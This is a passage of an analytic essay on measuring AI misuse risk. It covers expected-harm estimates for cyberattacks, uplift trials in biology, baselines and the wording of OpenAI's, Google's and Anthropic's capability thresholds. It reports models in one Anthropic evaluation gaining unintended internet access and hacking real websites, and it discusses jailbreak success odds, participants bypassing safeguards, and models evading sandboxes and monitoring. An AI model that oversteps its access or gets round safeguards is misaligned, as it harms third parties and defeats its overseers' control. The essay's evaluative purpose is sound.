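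For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, one of the paper's ten attack types, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. They assume that half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 5,000 attempts. The 60% success rate for these attempts comes from The Last Ones and is the only figure taken from a test. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.

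This calculation leaves out any help the model gives existing attackers. If the original 50,000 attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm would be $32 billion. So even the term that the test helps estimate depends on who uses the model.

Across all ten types, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the model is available to the public through the developer's servers. If the model's success rate on The Last Ones were 20% instead of 60%, the total would be $55.9 billion, and with no completions it would be $49.9 billion. The test result therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the total. Most of the rest comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing, which are committed by people like the criminal who scans small firms. The paper assumes success rates for these crimes without a comparable test.

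Who can access the model affects the estimate much more than the model's score does. For the same model, the estimate is $136 billion if anyone can download the weights and $0.3 billion if only vetted customers can use it.

Nearly all these inputs are the paper's own estimates. The exception is the starting figure of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage, which comes from a separate study and has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the values for the ten attack types to add up to that figure, and they cite no evidence for the effect of restricting access. They also leave out any benefit of AI to defenders.

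They strongly defend the conclusion that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. Even the lowest starting figure gives $13.6 billion, so the result would fall below $1 billion only if their assumptions about AI were too high by a factor of about 14. The conclusion is therefore fairly robust as a claim about what attackers gain, but less secure as a claim about net harm, because defenders use AI heavily against the same common crimes.

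### Why biology has no comparable figure

Anterola and colleagues don't calculate expected harm for biology. Cybersecurity analysts can check their estimates against breach reports and runs on simulated networks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is close to zero, nobody has measured the chance of completing a full chain, and h would be a hypothetical number of casualties. Experts can still estimate how likely a given kind of person is to get past each stage, but nobody can check those estimates against outcomes. No published exercise yet covers the full chain stage by stage with an explicit baseline and a method that several companies accept.

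The available tests also cover the steps of an attack unevenly. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews this problem, including what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. It covers work on benchmarks, human trials, the screening of DNA orders, safeguards and company frameworks. A benchmark score is one of several kinds of evidence about whether an attack would succeed.

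The paper by Anterola and colleagues describes how unevenly tests cover the steps of an attack. Tests cover planning well because the main barrier there is information, and models already score near the maximum on them. Written questions about laboratory troubleshooting cover part of the middle of the chain. Tests of obtaining materials are less developed, and the last physical stages have no generally accepted test. Epoch AI says that even benchmarks designed to test practical laboratory skills almost always miss many real-world complications.

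*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating an AI safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the evaluators measured and which claims the measurement supports. A high score on troubleshooting questions is evidence that a model can diagnose problems described in writing. It is much weaker evidence that a novice could notice the same problem at a laboratory bench, describe it accurately and carry out the remedy.

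Some newer tests cover several consecutive steps. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. It had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. This comes closer to testing a whole chain of steps than a question set does. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so its results are more relevant to a state programme than to a novice in a garage. OpenAI has not yet set a score that would count as concerning.

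Another test in the same system card covers the start of the chain. Two experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards to look for new ideas for biological threats, giving it only minimal, open-ended prompts. They judged it weak at combining known concepts in creative ways. This is some reassurance about a person who needs the model to supply an idea, but much less about an expert team that already has one.

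### Tests aimed at the bottleneck

If an attacker relies on a model for every step, the chance of completing the attack is at most the model's chance of success at its weakest step. If the model has a 5% chance at that step, the whole attack has a 5% chance or less. A good test of that step can therefore do more to rule out a danger than a dozen tests of easier steps. The second of the Frontier Model Forum's three strategies is based on this reasoning. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already called for attention to specific stages of the biological chain and for more precise threat models.

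A high score on the bottleneck is harder to interpret, because the attacker may still fail at another step. Other steps can also become the bottleneck. Raising the hard step in the five-step example from 5% to 95% would bring the chance of completing the chain to 62%, and the other four steps would then cause most of the failures.

Anterola and colleagues sketch a future warning line for biology that follows this reasoning. It would compare the estimated chance of completing the chain with and without the model, and require the gain to come mainly from the physical bottleneck stages. They exclude gains in planning and other information-heavy stages because models already do so well there that further improvement would hardly matter.

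That is right about further improvement, but the warning line is supposed to measure the whole gain over having no model. Suppose a novice without AI has a 20% chance of getting through the planning stage and a 1% chance of getting through all the physical stages, which gives him a 0.2% chance overall. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise his overall chance to 1%, which is still low but five times as high. In the expected-harm formula, the same number of attempts would then cause five times the harm. A warning line restricted to the physical stages would not capture this increase.

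Experts also disagree about where the bottleneck is. Many assessments assume that it is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers pick up by experience and find hard to put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises a RAND paper in which Brent and McKelvey dispute this. They argue that evaluators can break tacit knowledge down into separate abilities, many of which a model could explain in words, and that assessments relying on this barrier underestimate the risk. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, a test of advanced technique would measure performance on a step that some attackers can skip.

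The evidence doesn't settle whether AI can remove the physical barrier. The laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect, which suggests that written advice from mid-2025 models did not remove it. Automation might do more. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and deal with some equipment failures. The demonstration did not show that novices could do dangerous work, or measure how much it would help them.

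Evaluators can also look for bottlenecks in the scores they already have. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method from educational testing and found that many questions no longer distinguish one model from another. Recent gains came mainly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk, and including all the easy questions in an average would make those gains look smaller.

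Human trials could help show which tasks deserve this attention, but they are expensive. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the cost of a trial large enough to give a clear answer at millions. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) reports a proposal to combine the two. Researchers would record where trial participants succeeded and failed with a model's help, match those points to benchmark tasks, and rerun only the tasks on each new model. The tasks would then reflect difficulties that people had in the trial. They would still need occasional checking against a new trial, because a better model may solve the old difficulties and leave users stuck on a step that no earlier participant reached.

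## Uplift: compared with what, and for whom

Human trials can only estimate uplift, because it depends on what the same person would have achieved without the model. A person's first attempt at a task can affect their second, so trials compare randomly assigned groups rather than testing each person both with and without the model.

Uplift is different from absolute capability, which is how well the model does the task alone. A very capable model gives no uplift to someone who could already do the job, and little to someone who can't make use of its answers. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested novices on a set of molecular biology questions. Models working alone scored 49.2%, but novices who could consult several models scored 25.3%.

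*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from MIT, recommends testing people with ordinary tools, people with the model, and the model alone. The model's score when tested alone suggests how much more a practised user might get out of it.

### Measures of uplift

Suppose a person's chance of success is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it. Evaluators can report the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁/p₀, and these can rank two groups of people in opposite orders. In this hypothetical example, everyone makes one attempt:

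| | Novices | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Number who try | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success without the model | 1% | 40% |
| Chance of success with the model | 4% | 60% |
| Difference | 3 points | 20 points |
| Ratio | 4 | 1.5 |
| Additional successes | 30 | 2 |

The model helps novices more when uplift is measured as a ratio, but it helps trained people almost seven times as much when uplift is measured as a difference. The added harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does, as in Anterola and colleagues' formula, so neither measure is enough to calculate it. If only 50 novices tried, they would add 1.5 successes, fewer than the two added by trained people. If a trained person's success did 20 times as much damage as a novice's, the trained people's two additional successes would do more harm than the novices' 30.

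The model may also change how many people try. If it encouraged another thousand novices to try, the novices would have 80 successes instead of ten. A trial that assigns everyone the same task can't detect this effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it is easy to understand and lets researchers compare studies that use different scores. They give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect a study might need to detect. But success rates can't exceed 100%, so people who already succeed 40% of the time can improve by at most 2.5 times. A fivefold trigger would never apply to them, however dangerous they became. It would also miss the novices in the example, whose successes only quadruple.

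When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability, which calls for the closest scrutiny. That is sensible if the true baseline is zero, but a small trial can't establish that it is. With ten people in the control group, a true success rate of 25% would produce no successes about 6% of the time.

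Some published ratios compare odds instead of success rates. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a difference of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of roughly 3.4.

For people who would probably succeed anyway, time saved is a better measure than the change in their chance of success. A model that could do the same work as a state team's specialists might barely raise the team's chance of success, but the team could attack more networks with the same staff. Speed also helps anyone who risks discovery while they work. If that risk were 1% a day, finishing six days sooner would make an attacker about 6% more likely to finish undetected.

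Evaluators also have to choose between measuring the average gain and measuring the gain of the most successful participants. Suppose a plan needs a score of 80 to work. A model that raises ten people from 50 to 60 has an average gain of 10 points but produces no workable plan. A model that raises one person from 50 to 85 and doesn't help the other nine has an average gain of only 3.5 points, but it is more dangerous if one workable plan is enough.

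It is hard to know whether the best participant in an uplift study owes their success to the model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), had teams write attack plans. The highest-scoring team had a model and was skilled at jailbreaking. But after reading the team's chat logs and talking to its members, Mouton and colleagues attributed its strong biology score to careful reading of academic papers. The best score also tends to rise with the number of participants, so a fair comparison of best scores needs groups of equal size.

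### The baselines that frameworks name

All of these measures depend on what people have without the model, and developers' frameworks disagree about that.

OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical threats compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. In May 2026, it published a separate document on its legal obligations that kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The revision that OpenAI promised in August could still change the baseline.

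Google measures uplift for its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. This is close to OpenAI's baseline, but the two can give different results. If laboratory kits became easier to use between 2021 and 2026, Google's baseline would include that improvement, while an evaluator using OpenAI's baseline could mistake it for help from the model.

Anthropic uses a later baseline for novel weapons, comparing what a well-resourced team could do with a new model to what it could do with the best models of 2023. For known weapons, the test is whether the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but Anthropic's policy doesn't specify a baseline. Amazon's framework counts uplift beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. If those tools include rival AI models, Amazon's baseline rises whenever another company releases a better one.

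The choice can determine whether a model appears dangerous at all. Suppose a new model gives someone a 4% chance of success. The figures below are invented, and they apply every baseline to the same person, although the frameworks have different attackers in mind:

| Baseline | Developer | Chance without the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | OpenAI | 1% | 3 points |
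| Today's tools, without generative AI | Google | 1.2% | 2.8 points |
| Best models of 2023 | Anthropic, for novel weapons | 2% | 2 points |
| Other public tools, including rival models | Amazon | 3.6% | 0.4 points |

For automated AI research, the baseline is the speed of research. OpenAI compares a model's effect with its researchers' productivity and the pace of progress in 2024, while Google refers to "historical rates" without giving dates. Anthropic looks for progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant AI help.

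Trials can only approximate these baselines, because researchers can't, for example, give a control group the internet of 2021. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the control group's devices, which comes closest to Google's baseline. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasionally using AI tools for help with the study. A trial using Anthropic's baseline would need a group that used models from 2023.

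### How a moving baseline hides risk

If developers compare each model only with the one before it, risk can build up without ever causing an alarm. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards when a model adds at least one percentage point to an attacker's chance of success. The chance starts at 2%, and each new model adds 0.8 points:

| Generation | Chance of success | Gain over previous model | Gain over starting point |
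|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 2.8% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 6.0% | 0.8 | 4.0 |

After five generations, the attacker's chance of success has tripled, but the policy has never required safeguards. If each generation had been compared with the original starting point, the second would have triggered them.

The same thing can happen when two developers take turns releasing models. If each compares its new model with the other's latest one, the chance rises just as fast. Wallace and colleagues warn of the same problem with successive open-weight releases.

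A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because once one model has crossed the trigger, every later model will too, and the trigger no longer distinguishes a slight improvement from a large one. This problem is smaller than it sounds, since safeguards should stay in place for as long as the danger does. Developers can also report the gain over the previous model alongside the gain over the fixed baseline, though a trial would need another group of participants to measure both.

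### Comparing with rival models already on the market

There is a good case for taking rival models into account. Suppose a public model with no safeguards already gives novices a 4% chance of success, and a company is about to release another that would do the same. Withholding the new model would leave novices at 4%, since they could use the public one, and legitimate users would go without the new model's benefits.

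Google accepts this reasoning for release decisions but not for its thresholds. When judging whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it expects its own release to add little risk.

Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

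The main objection to this argument is that every developer can use it at once. Suppose three companies each sell a model that raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 4%. Removing any one model would leave the chance at 4%, so each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds no risk, although the three together have quadrupled it.

An additional model can add risk even when it is no more capable than the others. Suppose each model's safeguards fail against 10% of attackers, independently of the other models. With one model available, 10% of attackers get help, but with two, 19% do. If the rival's safeguards fail against half of attackers, adding the better-protected model raises the share from 50% to 55%. This supports Google's view that a model adds less risk when its rivals are poorly protected, but it still adds some. The comparison also stops holding if a rival company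 fixes its safeguards or withdraws its model. An open-weight model is a more stable basis for comparison because nobody can recall the copies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both place conditions on the argument. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. If two companies both followed the rule, they couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, but both could still weaken them until they were only slightly more protective than a third company that followed no such rule.

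Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve any Risk Report in which a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This acknowledgement informs readers about the total risk but doesn't reduce it.

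Comparison with rival models is therefore reasonable as one consideration in a release decision. It is a poor way to define a capability threshold, because a model could stop counting as dangerous once a second dangerous model appeared.

### From written plans to laboratory work

The early trials tested planning. Mouton and colleagues had 12 three-person teams play attackers such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist group. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan, which experts in biology and security scored from 1 to 9.

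Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, against 3.52 for plans written without one. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.64), and the published figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the study's limitations were too extensive for the result to be conclusive. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are more than three years old.

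Later models gave novices much more help with problems that can be solved on a computer. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one task, either with or without models. The overall odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

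On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without an AI model and 27.7% with one. Experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the novices' higher score less impressive.

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. On the eighth, novices without a model scored 58.2% and those with one 53.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The result is also unreliable because Zhang and colleagues mistakenly left a required section out of the instructions. Both groups received the published paper that described the method they needed, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed much of the models' advantage, since nobody had to search for it. If they are right, a model gives less uplift to an attacker who already has the right document.

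Laboratory studies have produced less clear results. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. They had two attempts at a common three-day procedure that uses harmless bacteria to produce a protein.

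The apparent uplift depends on when success is measured. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. Within two attempts, four finished with ChatGPT and three without. Chemical tests then confirmed the protein for three people with ChatGPT and two without. The ratio is 3, 1.3 or 1.5, but groups of five are too small for any of these figures to mean much. If ChatGPT had no effect, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

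The trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 novices worked alone in an equipped laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks used safe materials and served as a proxy for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people who had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. The ratio of the completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

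Other measures in the same trial favoured the models. In growing cells, which had the highest success rate of the three core tasks, 68.8% of people succeeded with a model and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across all the later tasks, the share of people who reached the step was higher with a model than without. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

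The models seem to have helped participants get started and follow step-by-step procedures. They were less useful when participants needed exact genetic sequences or the right materials, because the models often got these wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

### What a null result can rule out

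The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't rule out uplift from the models. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but almost everyone found the work too hard. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At the upper end of the confidence interval, access to the models would raise the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 17%. Among a thousand such novices, that would mean more than a hundred additional successes.

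Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing whether a result rules out a gain large enough to matter, instead of reporting that a difference is not significant. Their example of such a gain is fivefold, which the laboratory trial rules out because its whole interval lies below 5. But the trial would be inconclusive for someone who considers a doubling dangerous.

They also want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest gain of concern. This requires very large trials when success is rare. A trial would need roughly 700 people in each group, about nine times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to detect the hypothetical novices' rise from 1% to 4%. It would need only about 160 in each group to detect the trained people's rise from 40% to 60%. Trials are therefore least able to measure uplift among large numbers of people who each have a small chance of success, even though such people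 may account for most of the added harm.

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that formal significance tests suit this work, because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation. They would record in detail where participants fail and how they use the model. They also argue that uplift can't be defined clearly without an explicit threat model. For a lone attacker with poor equipment, the right measure may be whether they finish the task within a time limit, while for another attacker it may be whether they make enough of the product. Detailed observation is useful for finding out how a model helps, but a developer who wants to show that a model does not help still needs enough participants to rule out a dangerous gain.

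### Whom the participants stand for

The four trials describe different attackers, and all of them tested models that were at least several months old by the time the results came out:

| Trial | Participants | Attacker they resemble | Models and their age at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Teams with research experience, often including biology | An organised group planning an attack | Summer 2023; about six months |
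| Romero-Severson and colleagues | National laboratory staff new to laboratory work | A beginner with a good laboratory and an expert to ask | OpenAI's o1; about a year |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices, most of whom could program | A beginner solving problems on a computer | Mostly early to mid-2025; nine months to a year |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices, mostly undergraduates | A beginner working alone in an equipped laboratory | Mostly mid-2025; six months to a year |

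None of the four trials compared specialists with and without a model. RAND's teams came closest, but many of their members were not specialists in biological attacks, and they never entered a laboratory. The trials therefore don't show how much a model would help a state team. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that uplift may depend on a user's existing expertise, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much the models helped with growing cells, but nearly all of their participants had very little experience.

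A real attacker could be better or worse placed than the novices in these trials. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and their participants never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. But participants could not study outside their sessions or ask other people for help, and a strongly motivated attacker could do both.

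Safeguards also affect how far the results apply. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations, so their participants resemble people who have already bypassed them. Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards, but 89.6% of participants with model access gave no sign of difficulty getting around the safeguards. Developers may have strengthened safeguards since then.

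The models have improved. On virology troubleshooting questions, GPT-6 Astra by itself scored twice as high as novices using 2025 models did on the same kind of test. A novice using Astra might do much better than those in the trials, but the gain could be smaller than the difference in scores if novices still struggle to use the model's answers.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting each new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to past trials. Researchers would run a new trial only as an occasional check, or when the prediction crossed a warning threshold. To fit such a formula, they need trials that give the same task to similar people with several generations of models. The four trials differ in their tasks, participants and baselines as well as their models, so researchers can't use them to fit the formula.

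## What the wording of a threshold assumes

The capability thresholds in a developer's framework determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, so the developer could not decide this from an estimate of uplift alone, even a perfect one. The wording of the thresholds determines which attackers count, how much the model must do by itself and how bad the harm must be.

The current versions are OpenAI's from April 2025, Google's from April 2026 and Anthropic's from July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised in August to revise its version, most of which dates to 2023, because its models are approaching or reaching the critical levels. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, still uses the old thresholds.

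### Capability and expected harm

Some thresholds describe the harm that would probably follow from a model's capabilities. Others, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, describe the capabilities themselves. A model meets that threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI describes the harm it fears separately, so whether a model crosses the threshold doesn't depend on how many people want to misuse it.

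Google's cyber threshold is of the second kind. A model reaches the threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Whether it does depends on attackers and victims as well as the model, as in Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm.

Two hypothetical models show how the two kinds of threshold can give different results. Model A is so expensive to run that only three state teams can use it, and each team carries out one attack a year.

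| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Breaks into well-protected systems by itself | Helps criminals break into poorly protected small firms |
| Attempts per year | 3 | 1 million |
| Chance of success without the model | 90% | 1% |
| Chance of success with the model | 95% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $10 billion | $200,000 |
| Added harm per year | $1.5 billion | $4 billion |

Model A would cross OpenAI's Critical threshold and Model B would not. If a developer instead set a threshold at $2 billion of added harm a year, only Model B would cross it.

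OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had crossed a capability threshold, the Critical level, but that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The evidence for Astra's capability included a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, during which it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. If OpenAI is right, the released model would stay below a threshold based on the harm expected from its release.

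That judgement depends heavily on the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, eight attempts would give an attacker about a 50% chance of at least one success. OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and extra monitoring of risky accounts, so an estimate based only on the refusal rate overstates the attacker's chances.

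However, safeguards would not have kept Astra below Google's threshold, because Google defines its thresholds by the harm a model could cause without safeguards. It considers safeguards afterwards, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A very capable model could stay below the threshold only if the people able to use it gained little, as with Model A, or if society could absorb the attacks.

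Google's phrase could also mean either a higher chance of events that are each severe or many harms that add up to a severe total. Suppose 100 groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 5,000 people, and a model raises each group's chance of success by a thousandth of a percentage point. Severe events become slightly more likely, so the model crosses the threshold in the first sense. It doesn't cross it in the second, because it adds only five expected deaths a year. Model B is the opposite case, because no single break-in is severe but the total may be. For cyber, Google's reference to high-impact attacks suggests the first meaning.

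Capability thresholds are easier to test than harm thresholds, because an evaluator doesn't have to estimate how many criminals there are, and they are more stable. If better policing cut the attempts on small firms to 400,000 a year, Model B's added harm would fall to $1.6 billion, below the $2 billion threshold, even though the model had not changed. OpenAI's wording has a milder version of this problem, since a system that counts as well protected today may not in two years. But safeguards are meant to prevent harm, and a developer who looks only for impressive abilities could overlook Model B.

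### Actor, autonomy and harm

The three companies' biology and cyber thresholds differ in all three respects. Some of the biology thresholds also cover chemical weapons, and Google's cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Actor | What the model does | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Gives meaningful help | Attacks using known threats |
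| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enables the expert to develop a new threat, or does all the technical work without people | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Google, biology, tracked level | People with low to medium resources | Gives uplift | Significant but not severe |
| Google, biology, critical level | People with low to medium resources | Gives uplift | Severe |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Helps significantly | Potentially catastrophic |
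| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Replaces a scarce specialist | At least comparable to COVID-19 |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not named | Removes bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale | Many more attacks of existing kinds |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Not named | Attacks well-protected systems without human guidance | Possible catastrophe caused by one actor |
| Google, cyber, critical level | Not named | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks | Severe |
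| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | – | – |

Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. In April 2026 it added lower, tracked levels for risks that appear earlier, including one for biology but none for cyber.

The biology thresholds mostly specify who is using the model, but readers have to infer the attacker in the cyber thresholds from the task. OpenAI's High cyber threshold concerns attacks at scale, which fits a criminal who attacks thousands of small firms. Its Critical threshold concerns attacks on well-protected targets, which matter more to a state team. A model could cross the High threshold because it helped the criminal enormously, even if it did nothing for the state team.

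Google's biology thresholds leave out well-funded state programmes. Google expects people with low to medium resources to gain the most, which is plausible if states already employ experts. It also thinks these people are unlikely to be able to steal a well-protected model, and gives this as a reason for recommending only moderately strong protection for the weights.

A threshold about what a model can do without people requires testing the model alone, while a threshold about how much it helps someone requires measuring uplift. Suppose a model can complete 31 of an attack's 32 steps and needs a person for the other one. It fails a strict test of autonomy, but a criminal who spends ten minutes on the missing step in each attack could still run dozens of attacks a day.

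The level of harm varies just as much. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An engineered outbreak that killed 10,000 people would meet this definition but fall far short of the COVID-19 comparison in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

None of these thresholds specifies a success rate, a number of attempts or a budget. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes what a model "can" do, and a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can do the task in some sense. A developer could use a best-of-many score as evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, or a low average as evidence that it has not, without contradicting the framework.

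*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, expresses moderate concern about the framework's thresholds, especially for cyber. The post adds that cyber was the only category where crossing a threshold triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). A cyber threshold that is too high would therefore delay those safeguards too.

### How much help counts

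Thresholds based on help also have to specify how much help is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) found that "material uplift" was left undefined. OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance and Anthropic's "significantly help" have the same problem.

If the hypothetical novices' chance of success rises from 1% to 4%, one developer could call the increase meaningful because the chance quadruples, while another could call it negligible because 96% of novices still fail, and both would be using the words correctly. The number of novices should affect the answer, but the wording of these thresholds doesn't require anyone to estimate it.

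A threshold can reasonably leave some room for judgement. If a framework had defined meaningful help as a doubling of the success rate, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not have shown whether the models helped that much. A precise threshold might also tempt a developer to design tests on which its models score just below it.

A company can publish a provisional number for a threshold and say how uncertain the estimate is. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether the company has changed its standard between models. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes Google's tracked levels but finds a similar weakness: the framework still relies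 on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. It has none for cyberattacks and doesn't directly explain the omission, but it covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the company's August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks the argument is that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. He still finds the omission odd and thinks Anthropic needs to deal with cyber risk in practice.

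The disagreement depends partly on whether many smaller harms can add up to a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues estimate $67.9 billion of added cyber harm a year, which would come to about $204 billion over three years. That total might meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm if the losses counted together, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether they do. Under Anthropic's definition, even a very expensive crime wave might not count if global systems survived it.

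A stronger argument for a cyber threshold is that hacking ability can make other risks worse. OpenAI warns that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track and control every other risk. This concern applies even if no single cyberattack would be catastrophic.

Mowshowitz points out that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, which led to three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered the problem only in a later review. It has since raised its overall rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI may therefore capture some of the danger. But it covers models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, not a criminal who uses a model to attack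 strangers.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its novel-weapons threshold

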